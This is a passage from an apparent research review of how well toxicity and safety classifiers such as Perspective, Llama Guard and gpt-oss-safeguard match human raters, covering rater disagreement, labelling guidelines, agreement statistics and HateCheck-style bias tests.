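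By this measure, Llama Guard's rater equivalence is below one. The exact figure depends on how often the raters said "harmful". If they said it half the time, a program that always gave the same verdict would match them on 50% of items, and Llama Guard would be worth about 0.85 of a rater. With only 100 items, the five-point gap could be due to chance. The raters were also colleagues on the same project, so they may have agreed more than strangers would.

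### Tests for replacing a rater

Rater equivalence gives a number, but a researcher may only want to know whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision. The test requires at least three people to rate the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that rater agree with the remaining raters. Suppose rater D is left out, A and B label a comment harmful, and C labels it acceptable. If the model labels it harmful and D labels it acceptable, the model agrees with two of the three raters and D with only one, so only the model gets credit for that comment. If the model and D give the same label, both get credit.

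The researchers then compare how often the model did at least as well as D with how often D did at least as well as the model. Because a model is cheaper than a person, they allow it to fall short by a margin. Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The model counts as beating D if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for making several comparisons at once.

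For example, the model might do at least as well as D on 85 of 100 comments, and D at least as well as the model on 88. The three-point shortfall is within the ten-point margin for crowd workers, but 100 comments are too few to rule out a true shortfall of ten points (p ≈ 0.09). At the same rates over 300 comments, the model would count as beating D (p ≈ 0.01). A model can therefore fail the test because the researchers collected too few ratings, and it doesn't have to be better than a person to pass.

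Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered subjects such as restaurant reviews, summaries and skin lesions, but not toxicity. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. They warn that a model may pass because the human raters are poor, and advise researchers always to report how well the raters agreed with each other.

The test needs the same people to rate every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much disagreement rises, where disagreement is one minus Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the test shows that the rise is less than 10%. On labelled images with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least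 as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

They tested 18 general-purpose models on 20 datasets, three of which concern harm:

- On DICES, where three randomly drawn raters had an alpha of 0.20, four models passed with their best prompts.
- On ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse aimed at chatbots, the raters' alpha was 0.72. Replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro left it at 0.73, while replacing one with the small model Gemma 3 4B reduced it to 0.41.
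- On Measuring Hate Speech, no model passed with the default prompt.

The DICES result is weaker than it sounds, because the permitted loss grows as people agree less. With an alpha of 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so a model can pass even if alpha falls to just above 0.12, a loss of nearly 40% of the agreement beyond chance. On ConvAbuse, where people agree more, the margin is only 0.028. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The original Civil Comments raters had an alpha of 0.14 for toxicity, which is below that threshold.

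A model can also pass overall but match some groups of raters poorly. When Omar and colleagues repeated the DICES test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx raters.

Neither paper tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint or Llama Guard. The results show that some language models can replace a rater on some harm datasets, but not that these three classifiers can.

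### When raters and classifiers make the same mistakes

A rater equivalence of four means that a classifier's score is as useful as four raters' votes for predicting how another such rater would label a similar comment. That is a good reason to use the classifier when researchers want crowd-style labels for 63 million comments and can't afford to pay raters for them. A high rater equivalence doesn't show that the raters are right, because the classifier is measured against their judgments.

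Resnick and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that does have correct answers. If human labels are right on 90% of items and a classifier matches those labels on 90%, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

With 1,000 items, 100 labels are wrong and the classifier disagrees with 100 labels. If those are the same 100 items, the classifier is right every time. But each wrong label that the classifier repeats is one fewer disagreement, so to disagree with 100 labels in total it must also get one correctly labelled item wrong. Each repeated mistake therefore means two errors:

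| Wrong labels the classifier repeats | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 of 100 | 90% | 80% |

Researchers can't use the agreement score alone to tell these cases apart. Lam and Stork proposed a correction in 2003 that assumes the classifier's errors are independent of the raters' errors. In this example, the correction gives an estimated true accuracy of 100%. Resnick and colleagues consider this assumption generally unsafe.

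Comparing the classifier with a human panel can't reveal errors that the panel shares with the evaluation raters. If most raters mistake a quoted insult for an attack, a panel from the same population will make that mistake too, and the evaluation raters will mark it correct for both the panel and the classifier. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors either. Finding them requires labels from another source, such as specialists who know the subject or can see the whole conversation.

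A classifier that matches a panel overall may still do worse than the panel on some kinds of comments. It could be worth five raters on profanity and less than one on veiled threats, and profanity would dominate the average if it were more common. Researchers can check for this by calculating rater equivalence separately for each kind of comment, if they have enough examples.

Even an accurate rater equivalence may not last once people know that a classifier is in use. Resnick and colleagues use the term "fixed environment fallacy" for the assumption that nothing will change. Perspective, for instance, missed swearing written without spaces. If users learned to write this way, the classifier would be worth fewer raters, because human moderators could still read the swearing.

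## Why raters disagree and whether written rules remove the disagreement

When raters split on a comment, some may have misread it, or they may have different ideas of what is harmful. Clearer instructions and more careful raters should reduce misreadings but not differences over what is harmful. A developer therefore needs to know the cause before deciding whether to correct the labels or keep the disagreement.

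### Four causes of disagreement

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on labelling toxic comments. It sorts the causes of disagreement into differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and randomness. It also distinguishes reducible disagreement, which shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which doesn't.

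The taxonomy's groups don't match this distinction. Its group for differences between raters, for example, includes both sincere opinions and the habit of scanning for swear words to finish faster. A more useful division separates slips of attention, missing context, unclear instructions and settled differences in values or experience, because researchers can test for each by changing one part of the task.

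| Cause | Example | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | A rater skims a long comment and misses an insult near the end | Ask the same person again | The answer often changes |
| Missing context | An insult could be a joke between friends | Show the rest of the thread | Raters agree more |
| Unclear instructions | Nothing explains whether a quoted insult counts | Add a rule about quotations | Raters agree more |
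| Values or experience | Raters differ on whether a political jibe is racist | Ask again, with the thread and more time | Each person gives the same answer as before |

The best evidence on slips comes from people who labelled the same comment twice. Gordon and colleagues found that these people contradicted themselves much less often than they disagreed with one another. Repeated labels measure this kind of variation directly, although Zhang and colleagues write that they know of no work on it. The test works best when the two labels are given close together, because people can also change their minds.

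Timing is weaker evidence of inattention, because raters can sincerely judge obvious cases quickly. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long raters spent on each conversation and counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the two-minute median. Many very fast answers suggest inattention, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from errors needs more work.

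Researchers test whether missing context causes disagreement by showing raters more of the conversation. Yu and colleagues (cited by Zhang and colleagues) found that background context changed people's judgments of most comments. But more context doesn't necessarily increase agreement, because the same thread might convince one rater that an insult was a joke and another that it was part of a harassment campaign.

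Raters can also disagree about a single comment for several reasons at once. If someone quotes a slur to criticise it, one rater may overlook the quotation marks, another may not know whether a quoted slur counts as harmful, and a third may believe that nobody should repeat the word. A rule about quotations would settle which label to give, but the third rater would still consider the comment harmful.

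### Raters' identities and attitudes

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether raters' identities affect their labels. They gave 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset to three groups of Americans aged 18 to 35. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Each comment received ratings from five people in each group.

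The table compares the odds that each group would apply a label. A value below 1 means the control group was less likely to apply it.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ raters | Control compared with African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

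Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ raters had called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would mean the control group called 19.3% toxic. The largest gap is for threats, which are rare. If African American raters had called 2% of comments threats, the control group would have called 1.4% threats.

Groups of raters can differ more on particular comments than in their overall averages. Raters labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic", which Goyal and colleagues scored from −2 to 1. The African American group's average score differed from the control group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ group's did so on 12.5%. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of comments on which the averages were equal.

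Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five people. If half the raters in every group would call a comment "toxic" and the other half "not toxic", the averages of two groups of five would still differ by at least one point 11% of the time. Goyal and colleagues published the individual ratings, so researchers could estimate the effect of chance by shuffling ratings between groups and counting the gaps again.

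The control group considered more of the comments with large gaps toxic than the African American raters did, 7.2% compared with 4.5%, so the African American raters weren't simply stricter. These percentages must be shares of all 25,500 comments, because they are too small to be shares of the comments with large gaps. The scale ends at 1, so two averages can be a full point apart only if the lower, more toxic one is 0 or less, which means at least one group must have found nearly every such comment toxic. On this reading, the control group considered about 58% of those comments toxic, and the African American group about 36%.

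The rater groups might have differed more without the entry test. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, which favours people who share the researchers' idea of toxicity. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups, so it probably had less effect on ratings of comments about them.

DICES allows similar comparisons because the same people rated every conversation in its smaller set. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. Latino raters agreed with one another most when agreement was measured by inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when it was measured by the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The second measure doesn't correct for chance, and neither shows whether the groups differed over which conversations were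 unsafe.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions on topics such as free speech, racism and tradition. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no insults based on identity.

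People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the five anti-Black posts less racist (r = −0.57). Their scores explained about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of those posts. Raters' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59.

This is strong evidence of settled differences in values, because careless mistakes wouldn't follow people's beliefs so closely. The link could be weaker for ordinary comments, because the posts include complaints such as "Where is white history month?", which resemble the beliefs that the scale measures. But the link also appeared in a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets.

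Raters with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but this association was very weak (r = 0.09). A rater can therefore be strict about swearing and lenient about racism, so a single measure of strictness would miss much of the disagreement.

Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with ratings from those who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and they describe the test as a pilot. They suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts, as the high-scoring raters do. The correlations can't show this, because they would be the same if every Perspective score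 were 0.2 higher.

Experts and amateurs can also disagree, and which group labels more content as harmful varies by study. In DICES, the experts found more conversations unsafe than the crowd did. In a study by Waseem, cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had training. Zhang and colleagues describe the amateurs' extra labels as wrong, but that is true only if the experts' standard is correct.

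### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should choose between two aims before they collect labels. Descriptive labelling records what raters believe, like an opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief set out in written guidelines, whether or not they share it.

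In a descriptive dataset, disagreement among raters may reflect real differences in public opinion, while in a prescriptive one it shows that the guidelines are unclear or that someone applied them wrongly. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets follow neither aim, so their labels are neither a useful survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

In one experiment, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

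| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, while the short definition made almost no difference. Raters given the short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal view, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions.

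The guidelines led people to choose the same tweets more consistently, without making almost every tweet acceptable. The agreement rates and kappas imply that the rarer label, presumably "hateful", made up between 17% and 20% of the votes in all three groups.

This also raises the highest accuracy a classifier could reach when scored against one rater's labels. The calculated limit is between 74% and 85% for raters who give their personal view, and between 94% and 97% for those who follow the guidelines. A classifier could therefore score much higher on the guideline-based labels without being any better at predicting what people find hateful.

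An earlier experiment also found that a short definition had little effect. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees. They gave 25 of them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and asked the other 31 for their own opinion. Across three questions about each tweet, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition didn't consistently increase it. Even the six researchers, who knew the existing definitions, had an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set.

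The definition did affect what people wanted Twitter to remove. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly adjusted their own opinions to fit the definition.

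Although individuals disagreed, the two groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups. If individual reliability is between 0.20 and 0.25, two groups of this size should correlate at about 0.87 to 0.90 even if the definition doesn't affect the order. Averaging over 25 or 31 people removes much of the individual variation, so a large panel can give stable vote shares even when agreement between individuals is low.

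### Raters trained to apply a policy

More recent projects show that raters still disagree on some posts when they follow detailed guidelines. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two raters independently applied written guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 randomly selected posts, settled 21 of these by discussion and refined the guidelines. With the refined guidelines, they still disagreed on 163 posts from a group that Bluesky had moderated and 120 from a "near-moderated" group. Most of these disagreements involved rude, intolerant or threatening content. The raters agreed on every post in a group of safe posts.

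A third person decided all the later disputes, so the final labels for those posts depend on one person's reading of the guidelines. A classifier that disagrees with that person may agree with one of the first two raters.

Rater training also affects what an agreement figure means. Raters for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation for posts that combine images and text, first labelled a practice set and discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator. The researchers rightly excluded the practice set from their agreement figures, but the raters had still learned one adjudicator's interpretation. Researchers would need a second team, trained separately on the same written policy, to find out how much of the agreement comes from the policy itself.

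A policy can also change after the labels are finished. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters labelled tweets using the version of Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy in force when the data were collected. If Twitter later permits something that version banned, a classifier that follows the new policy will score lower against those labels.

Researchers could learn more from each disagreement if they knew which rule each rater had used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording this for every item, because most datasets don't link labels to guidelines. If two raters cite different rules, the policy may need to rank them. If they cite the same rule, its wording may be ambiguous.

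Changing a rule is another way to check whether a rater or a classifier is following it. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five raters label the same texts under three written criteria. A rater who gives the same verdict under criteria that should produce different ones is probably relying on personal opinion.

### Keeping every vote or enforcing one policy

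Some researchers argue that datasets should preserve disagreement. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this approach perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect several opinions but may still combine them into one label. In its strong form, they keep every label when they train and test a model.

Part of their argument is that a majority label may represent few of the raters who produced it. In one of their examples, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images with an alpha of 0.76, but none matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. This objection is weak if each image has a correct diagnosis, because the majority may be right more often than any one doctor. It is stronger for insults, where a minority vote may be a valid opinion instead of an error.

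Perspectivists also argue that raters' individual votes contain information a model can use. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on combined labels had low confidence on texts that divided raters. Training on the individual labels increased that confidence. This suggests that combining the labels discarded useful information, though greater confidence doesn't guarantee better predictions.

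Cabitza and colleagues also want minority views to count. Keeping the votes is only a first step. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, ten of whom belong to the group it targets. If nine of those ten and 18 of the other 90 find it harmful, the share of harmful votes is 0.27. A model that predicts vote shares perfectly will give the comment a low score, even though 90% of the raters from the targeted group found it harmful.

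To give those objections more weight, a platform needs to know who cast each vote and decide whose opinion matters most. Jury learning, a method that Röttger and colleagues cite, predicts how a panel with chosen characteristics would judge a text, but someone still has to choose the panel. Members of a targeted group may also disagree with one another, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* hypothesizes that agreement about slurs is low within communities.

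Strong perspectivism has practical drawbacks too. It requires more raters, as well as training methods that can handle several labels per item, and it leaves no single right answer to test against. Cabitza and colleagues also list separating opinion from error as an unsolved problem.

The argument for a single policy is that platforms need to treat similar posts the same way. Röttger and colleagues point out that social media companies already moderate by detailed rules, including 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. Written rules also let outsiders see which standard a company applies and object to it. This is harder with a score based on thousands of votes, because no one has to explain the result.

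Raters can apply a policy consistently even if it is unfair, so agreement figures can't be used to detect a bias that the guidelines introduce. If guidelines class every slur as hate speech, for example, raters can agree almost perfectly while mislabelling speech by people who use a slur for themselves. Sap and colleagues note that some datasets with detailed definitions still show bias against African American English.

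A company could combine the two approaches by surveying people's opinions before it writes a policy, then having trained raters apply the policy consistently. The survey would show how many people oppose each rule, and the trained raters' labels would show whether moderators can follow it.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input and decide whether a text breaks it. Llama Guard had already taken a list of categories as input in this way. In October 2025, OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with downloadable weights that is trained to reason from whatever policy a developer provides. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining the model.

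OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if its labels matched the reference labels for every policy. The table also gives F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test set and on ToxicChat. Safety Reasoner is a similar classifier that OpenAI uses internally.

| Model | Exact match on all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
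|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

With the extra training, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the general models they came from by more than 11 percentage points on the internal test, but by only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public test sets.

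Exact match is a strict measure because a model must get every policy right, so a score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If a test used ten policies and errors on each were independent, a model would need 92.6% accuracy on every policy to score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need 85.7%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from this figure.

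People would also find it hard to agree on all ten policies for the same text. Röttger and colleagues measured 93.7% agreement between raters who used detailed guidelines. If two raters agreed at that rate on each of ten policies and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all ten for only about 52% of texts. Real disagreements tend to cluster on the same difficult texts, which would raise that figure.

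OpenAI calls its reference labels "golden set labels", but doesn't say who made them or how often those people agreed. Without a human score on the same test, readers can't tell whether Safety Reasoner's 52.2% is close to what a trained moderator would achieve or far below it.

The public tests have a different problem, because the models weren't following the rules the raters used. For the 2022 test set, OpenAI gave the models its internal policies and adapted one of them to allow for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based partly on its own policies. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be correct under the instructions the models were given.

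OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Those examples may teach a classifier how moderators decide cases that the written rule leaves unclear. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can help a developer find misinterpretations of a policy, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content or fail to reflect the policy.

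A high score for a policy-reading classifier means it agrees with the people who interpret the policy. Testing whether it also agrees with the public requires a sample of people who give their own opinions without the policy. Suppose a classifier matches the policy's interpreters on 950 of 1,000 texts, and the interpreters match the public majority on 700. The classifier must then match the public majority on between 650 and 750 texts. If it read the policy perfectly, it would match on exactly 700, and only a different policy could bring it closer to public opinion.

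## Whether high agreement shows that a shared concept of harm was learned

A classifier can agree with raters because it has learned what they mean by harm, or because it has learned features that usually accompany harm in the texts they labelled. People who cite a high score may be making any of three claims:

- Prediction: the classifier predicts majority labels on texts like those in its training data.
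- Clear cases: the classifier gets the right answer on texts that nearly everyone judges the same way, wherever they come from.
- Concept: the classifier represents what people mean by harm and would apply it to new kinds of text.

The prediction claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, and a program flags every comment that contains a word from a list of insults. If those words appear in 90 of the harmful comments and 10 of the acceptable ones, the program has 90% precision, 90% recall and 98% accuracy. On a forum where people discuss abuse they have received, most comments with those words might be quotations. The program would flag all of these quotations, although hardly any reader would call them harmful.

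### The argument from agreement

A supporter of the concept claim could argue as follows:

1. The classifier matches the labels of texts kept out of its training about as well as people do.
2. Those labels express a concept that people share.
3. The best explanation for the match is that the classifier has that concept, and not just features that tend to go with it.
4. A concept, once learned, carries over to new cases.

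If all four premises are true, the classifier should judge new kinds of text roughly as people would.

Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about GPT-4, a general language model, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He claims that GPT-4's answers about whether an outcome is good or bad are nearly as reliable as an average person's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected the "value identification problem", specifying what people value in a form that a machine can use, to be hard because human values are complex. Barnett thinks GPT-4 shows that it is easier than they suggested.

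Barnett paraphrases MIRI as replying that the main difficulty was always getting an AI system to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care about them. MIRI therefore doesn't dispute the claim that GPT-4 understands human values, only how much follows from it.

Barnett also rejects as unreasonable the standard that a machine's moral judgment must be much better than a person's to prevent a catastrophe, partly because MIRI's own examples concerned judgments that ordinary people make easily. But average human reliability may be enough for some uses and not for others. If a judge wrongly gives its highest score to 1% of drafts, all of them harmful, someone who checks one random draft will rarely see the error. But a system that writes 100 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with a harmful draft 63% of the time.

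The natural abstraction hypothesis would support the third premise. It is the proposal that different learning systems, including people, tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. Neither this hypothesis nor Barnett's post is about safety classifiers, so the evidence below can't settle whether they are right, but it can show how reliably high agreement indicates a shared concept.

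### How much of the concept people share

Some classifiers satisfy the first premise on familiar data. The Wikipedia classifier ranked comments from its own collection at least as well as three crowd workers. Llama Guard did slightly worse than one rater in a small comparison. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its moderation endpoint.

The best evidence that people share a concept of harm comes from clear cases. For *HateCheck*, researchers wrote 3,901 short texts that they considered clearly hateful or clearly not. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, and left out humour because the experts they interviewed disagreed about it. Five trained raters then labelled each text. At least four of the five agreed with the researchers on 99.4% of the texts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.93. People can therefore agree almost perfectly about a large and varied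 set of examples, although the result doesn't show how common such examples are online.

Averaging raters' votes supports the view that high agreement shows a shared concept of harm was learned, because a classifier can learn a stable pattern from the pooled votes even when raters often disagree. That pattern might be a concept that all the raters share, with some noise added, or a compromise between several different concepts.

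In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied borderline prompts. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range, and 100 people in the United States rated all of them from 0 to 100.

Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (Spearman correlation 0.59), and people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One contested prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A student and a person in danger might both ask this, so raters who understand the prompt equally well can still give it very different scores.

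The researchers also tested how well one shared standard predicts individual ratings. They gave GPT-4.1 the average ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict each person's ratings for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 25 points on average. When it was given that person's own ratings of the 100 prompts instead, the error fell to 20 points. Some of this improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale, since someone who rates everything 15 points higher than average may still agree with others about which prompts are worse. Much of the error remained even with personal examples, so differences between people's standards are only one reason ratings are hard to predict.

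The premise that people share a concept of harm holds well for clear cases and less well for borderline ones. A classifier that matches the majority label on borderline items has learned how the majority judges them, which is useful for predicting labels but isn't a concept that everyone shares.

### False alarms on the names of groups

High agreement supports the third premise only if a classifier that hadn't learned a shared concept of harm would have scored lower. When the test set is drawn from the same pool as the training data, such a classifier would often score just as high, because a feature that accompanied harm in training will also accompany it in the test.

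According to Google, early versions of Perspective's toxicity model did well on test data, and Jigsaw audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Users then found that the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned particular groups. A second audit showed that most training comments containing words for race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were correct, but the model had too few harmless examples to learn that the words themselves were neutral.

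*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in a public dataset of this kind were labeled toxic. A classifier that flagged all 868 would be wrong about 370 of them. In a collection of 100,000 comments, those errors would lower its overall accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss them.

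Evaluators can also miss the problem if they test each group separately. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| Comments | Acceptable | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every acceptable one, so the ROC AUC is 1 in both rows. But a threshold low enough to flag the toxic comments that don't mention gay people will also flag every acceptable comment that does.

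Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) devised measures for this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. One is the chance that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a group gets a higher score than an acceptable comment that does. In the example above, that chance is zero. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, applied their measures to two versions of Perspective, using synthetic sentences and a new collection of nearly 2 million comments. The later version, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce the problem, showed less bias but still some.

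Disagreement between raters can't explain these false alarms, because Jigsaw found that the labels were correct, and few people would call a comment toxic just because it names a group. The model had learned to predict toxicity in its data partly from the names of groups.

### Pairs of similar texts

*HateCheck* tests the third premise more directly, because its texts separate hate from features that usually go with it. Each non-hateful text is a small variation on a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The final version has 3,728 texts in 29 groups, each testing one kind of expression. The researchers removed every text on which fewer than four of the five raters agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same templates.

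They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. It labelled 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. These are some of the results by type of text:

| Type of text | Correct label | Labelled correctly by Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% |
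| Implicit insult, such as that a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Swearing that isn't aimed at a group | Not hateful | 98.0% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statement that names a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Slur reclaimed by members of the group | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Criticism of hate speech that quotes it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Denial of a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

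A simple rule that flags any text naming a group and containing a hostile word would produce much of this pattern. The rule catches threats and explicit hatred. It passes ordinary swearing, which names no group, and most neutral statements, which contain no hostile word. It also flags quotations and denials of hate, because they contain both a group name and a hostile word.

The rule doesn't explain all of Perspective's results. Perspective caught most of the implicit insults, some of which contain no obviously hostile word, so it had learned more than a list of words. It also flagged nearly half of the positive statements, which the rule would pass. Strong feelings about a group, hostile or not, may have raised its score.

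The claim that a classifier learned a shared concept of hate includes applying that concept to new texts as people do. A classifier that can't distinguish a hateful statement from its denial won't do this. Perspective's errors may come from mishandling grammar, such as the effect of "no" at the start of a sentence, rather than from lacking the concept, but they still count against the claim.

Disagreement between raters can't account for these errors either. A kappa of 0.93 implies that two *HateCheck* raters agreed on about 97% of the original texts. The best possible classifier would then have matched a randomly chosen rater on between 97% and 98.5% of them, by the formula for accuracy against one rater. Perspective was 77% accurate overall, while flagging every text would have been 69% accurate, because 69% of the texts are hateful.

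We can't infer much from these percentages about ordinary traffic, where denials and quotations of hate are probably much rarer. Many of the texts also come from the same templates with a different group filled in. The 133 denials, for example, are about 19 sentences repeated for seven groups, and Perspective got five of the 133 right. The test is also from 2020, before Jigsaw introduced its multilingual model, so it doesn't describe the current service. It is still evidence about whether high agreement shows that a model learned a shared concept of harm, because the older Perspective models also had high scores on data like their own.

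Passing the tests in *HateCheck* doesn't show that a classifier has learned a shared concept of harm. The paper notes that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

### One model for many languages

Classifiers that work in many languages give supporters a better argument. A list of English insults does not help detect abuse in Bengali, so a single model that recognises abuse in languages for which it has few labelled examples must have learned something about meaning and not only about particular words.

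This is good evidence against the simplest kind of shortcut, but a shortcut can also carry over between languages. A model that has learned to associate gay people with toxicity in English may make the same association with the Spanish word for "gay". Good average performance across languages therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a concept of harm or a topic that often accompanies it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) can test for this with contrasting texts of the same kind in ten languages. It has 27 groups of tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25.

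In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught a much larger share of harmful replies in English than in other languages.

### Commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether these problems persisted in five commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, shortly before OpenAI released its current moderation model.

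Their results on two of the four datasets, Civil Comments and ToxiGen, are especially useful here because they kept only texts that all raters had labeled the same way. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements that insult a group without slurs or swearing. Half the texts in each set are harmful.

| Dataset | Classifier | ROC AUC | False-positive rate | Harmful texts missed |
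|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Civil Comments | OpenAI | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 0.829 | 1.2% | 75.4% |
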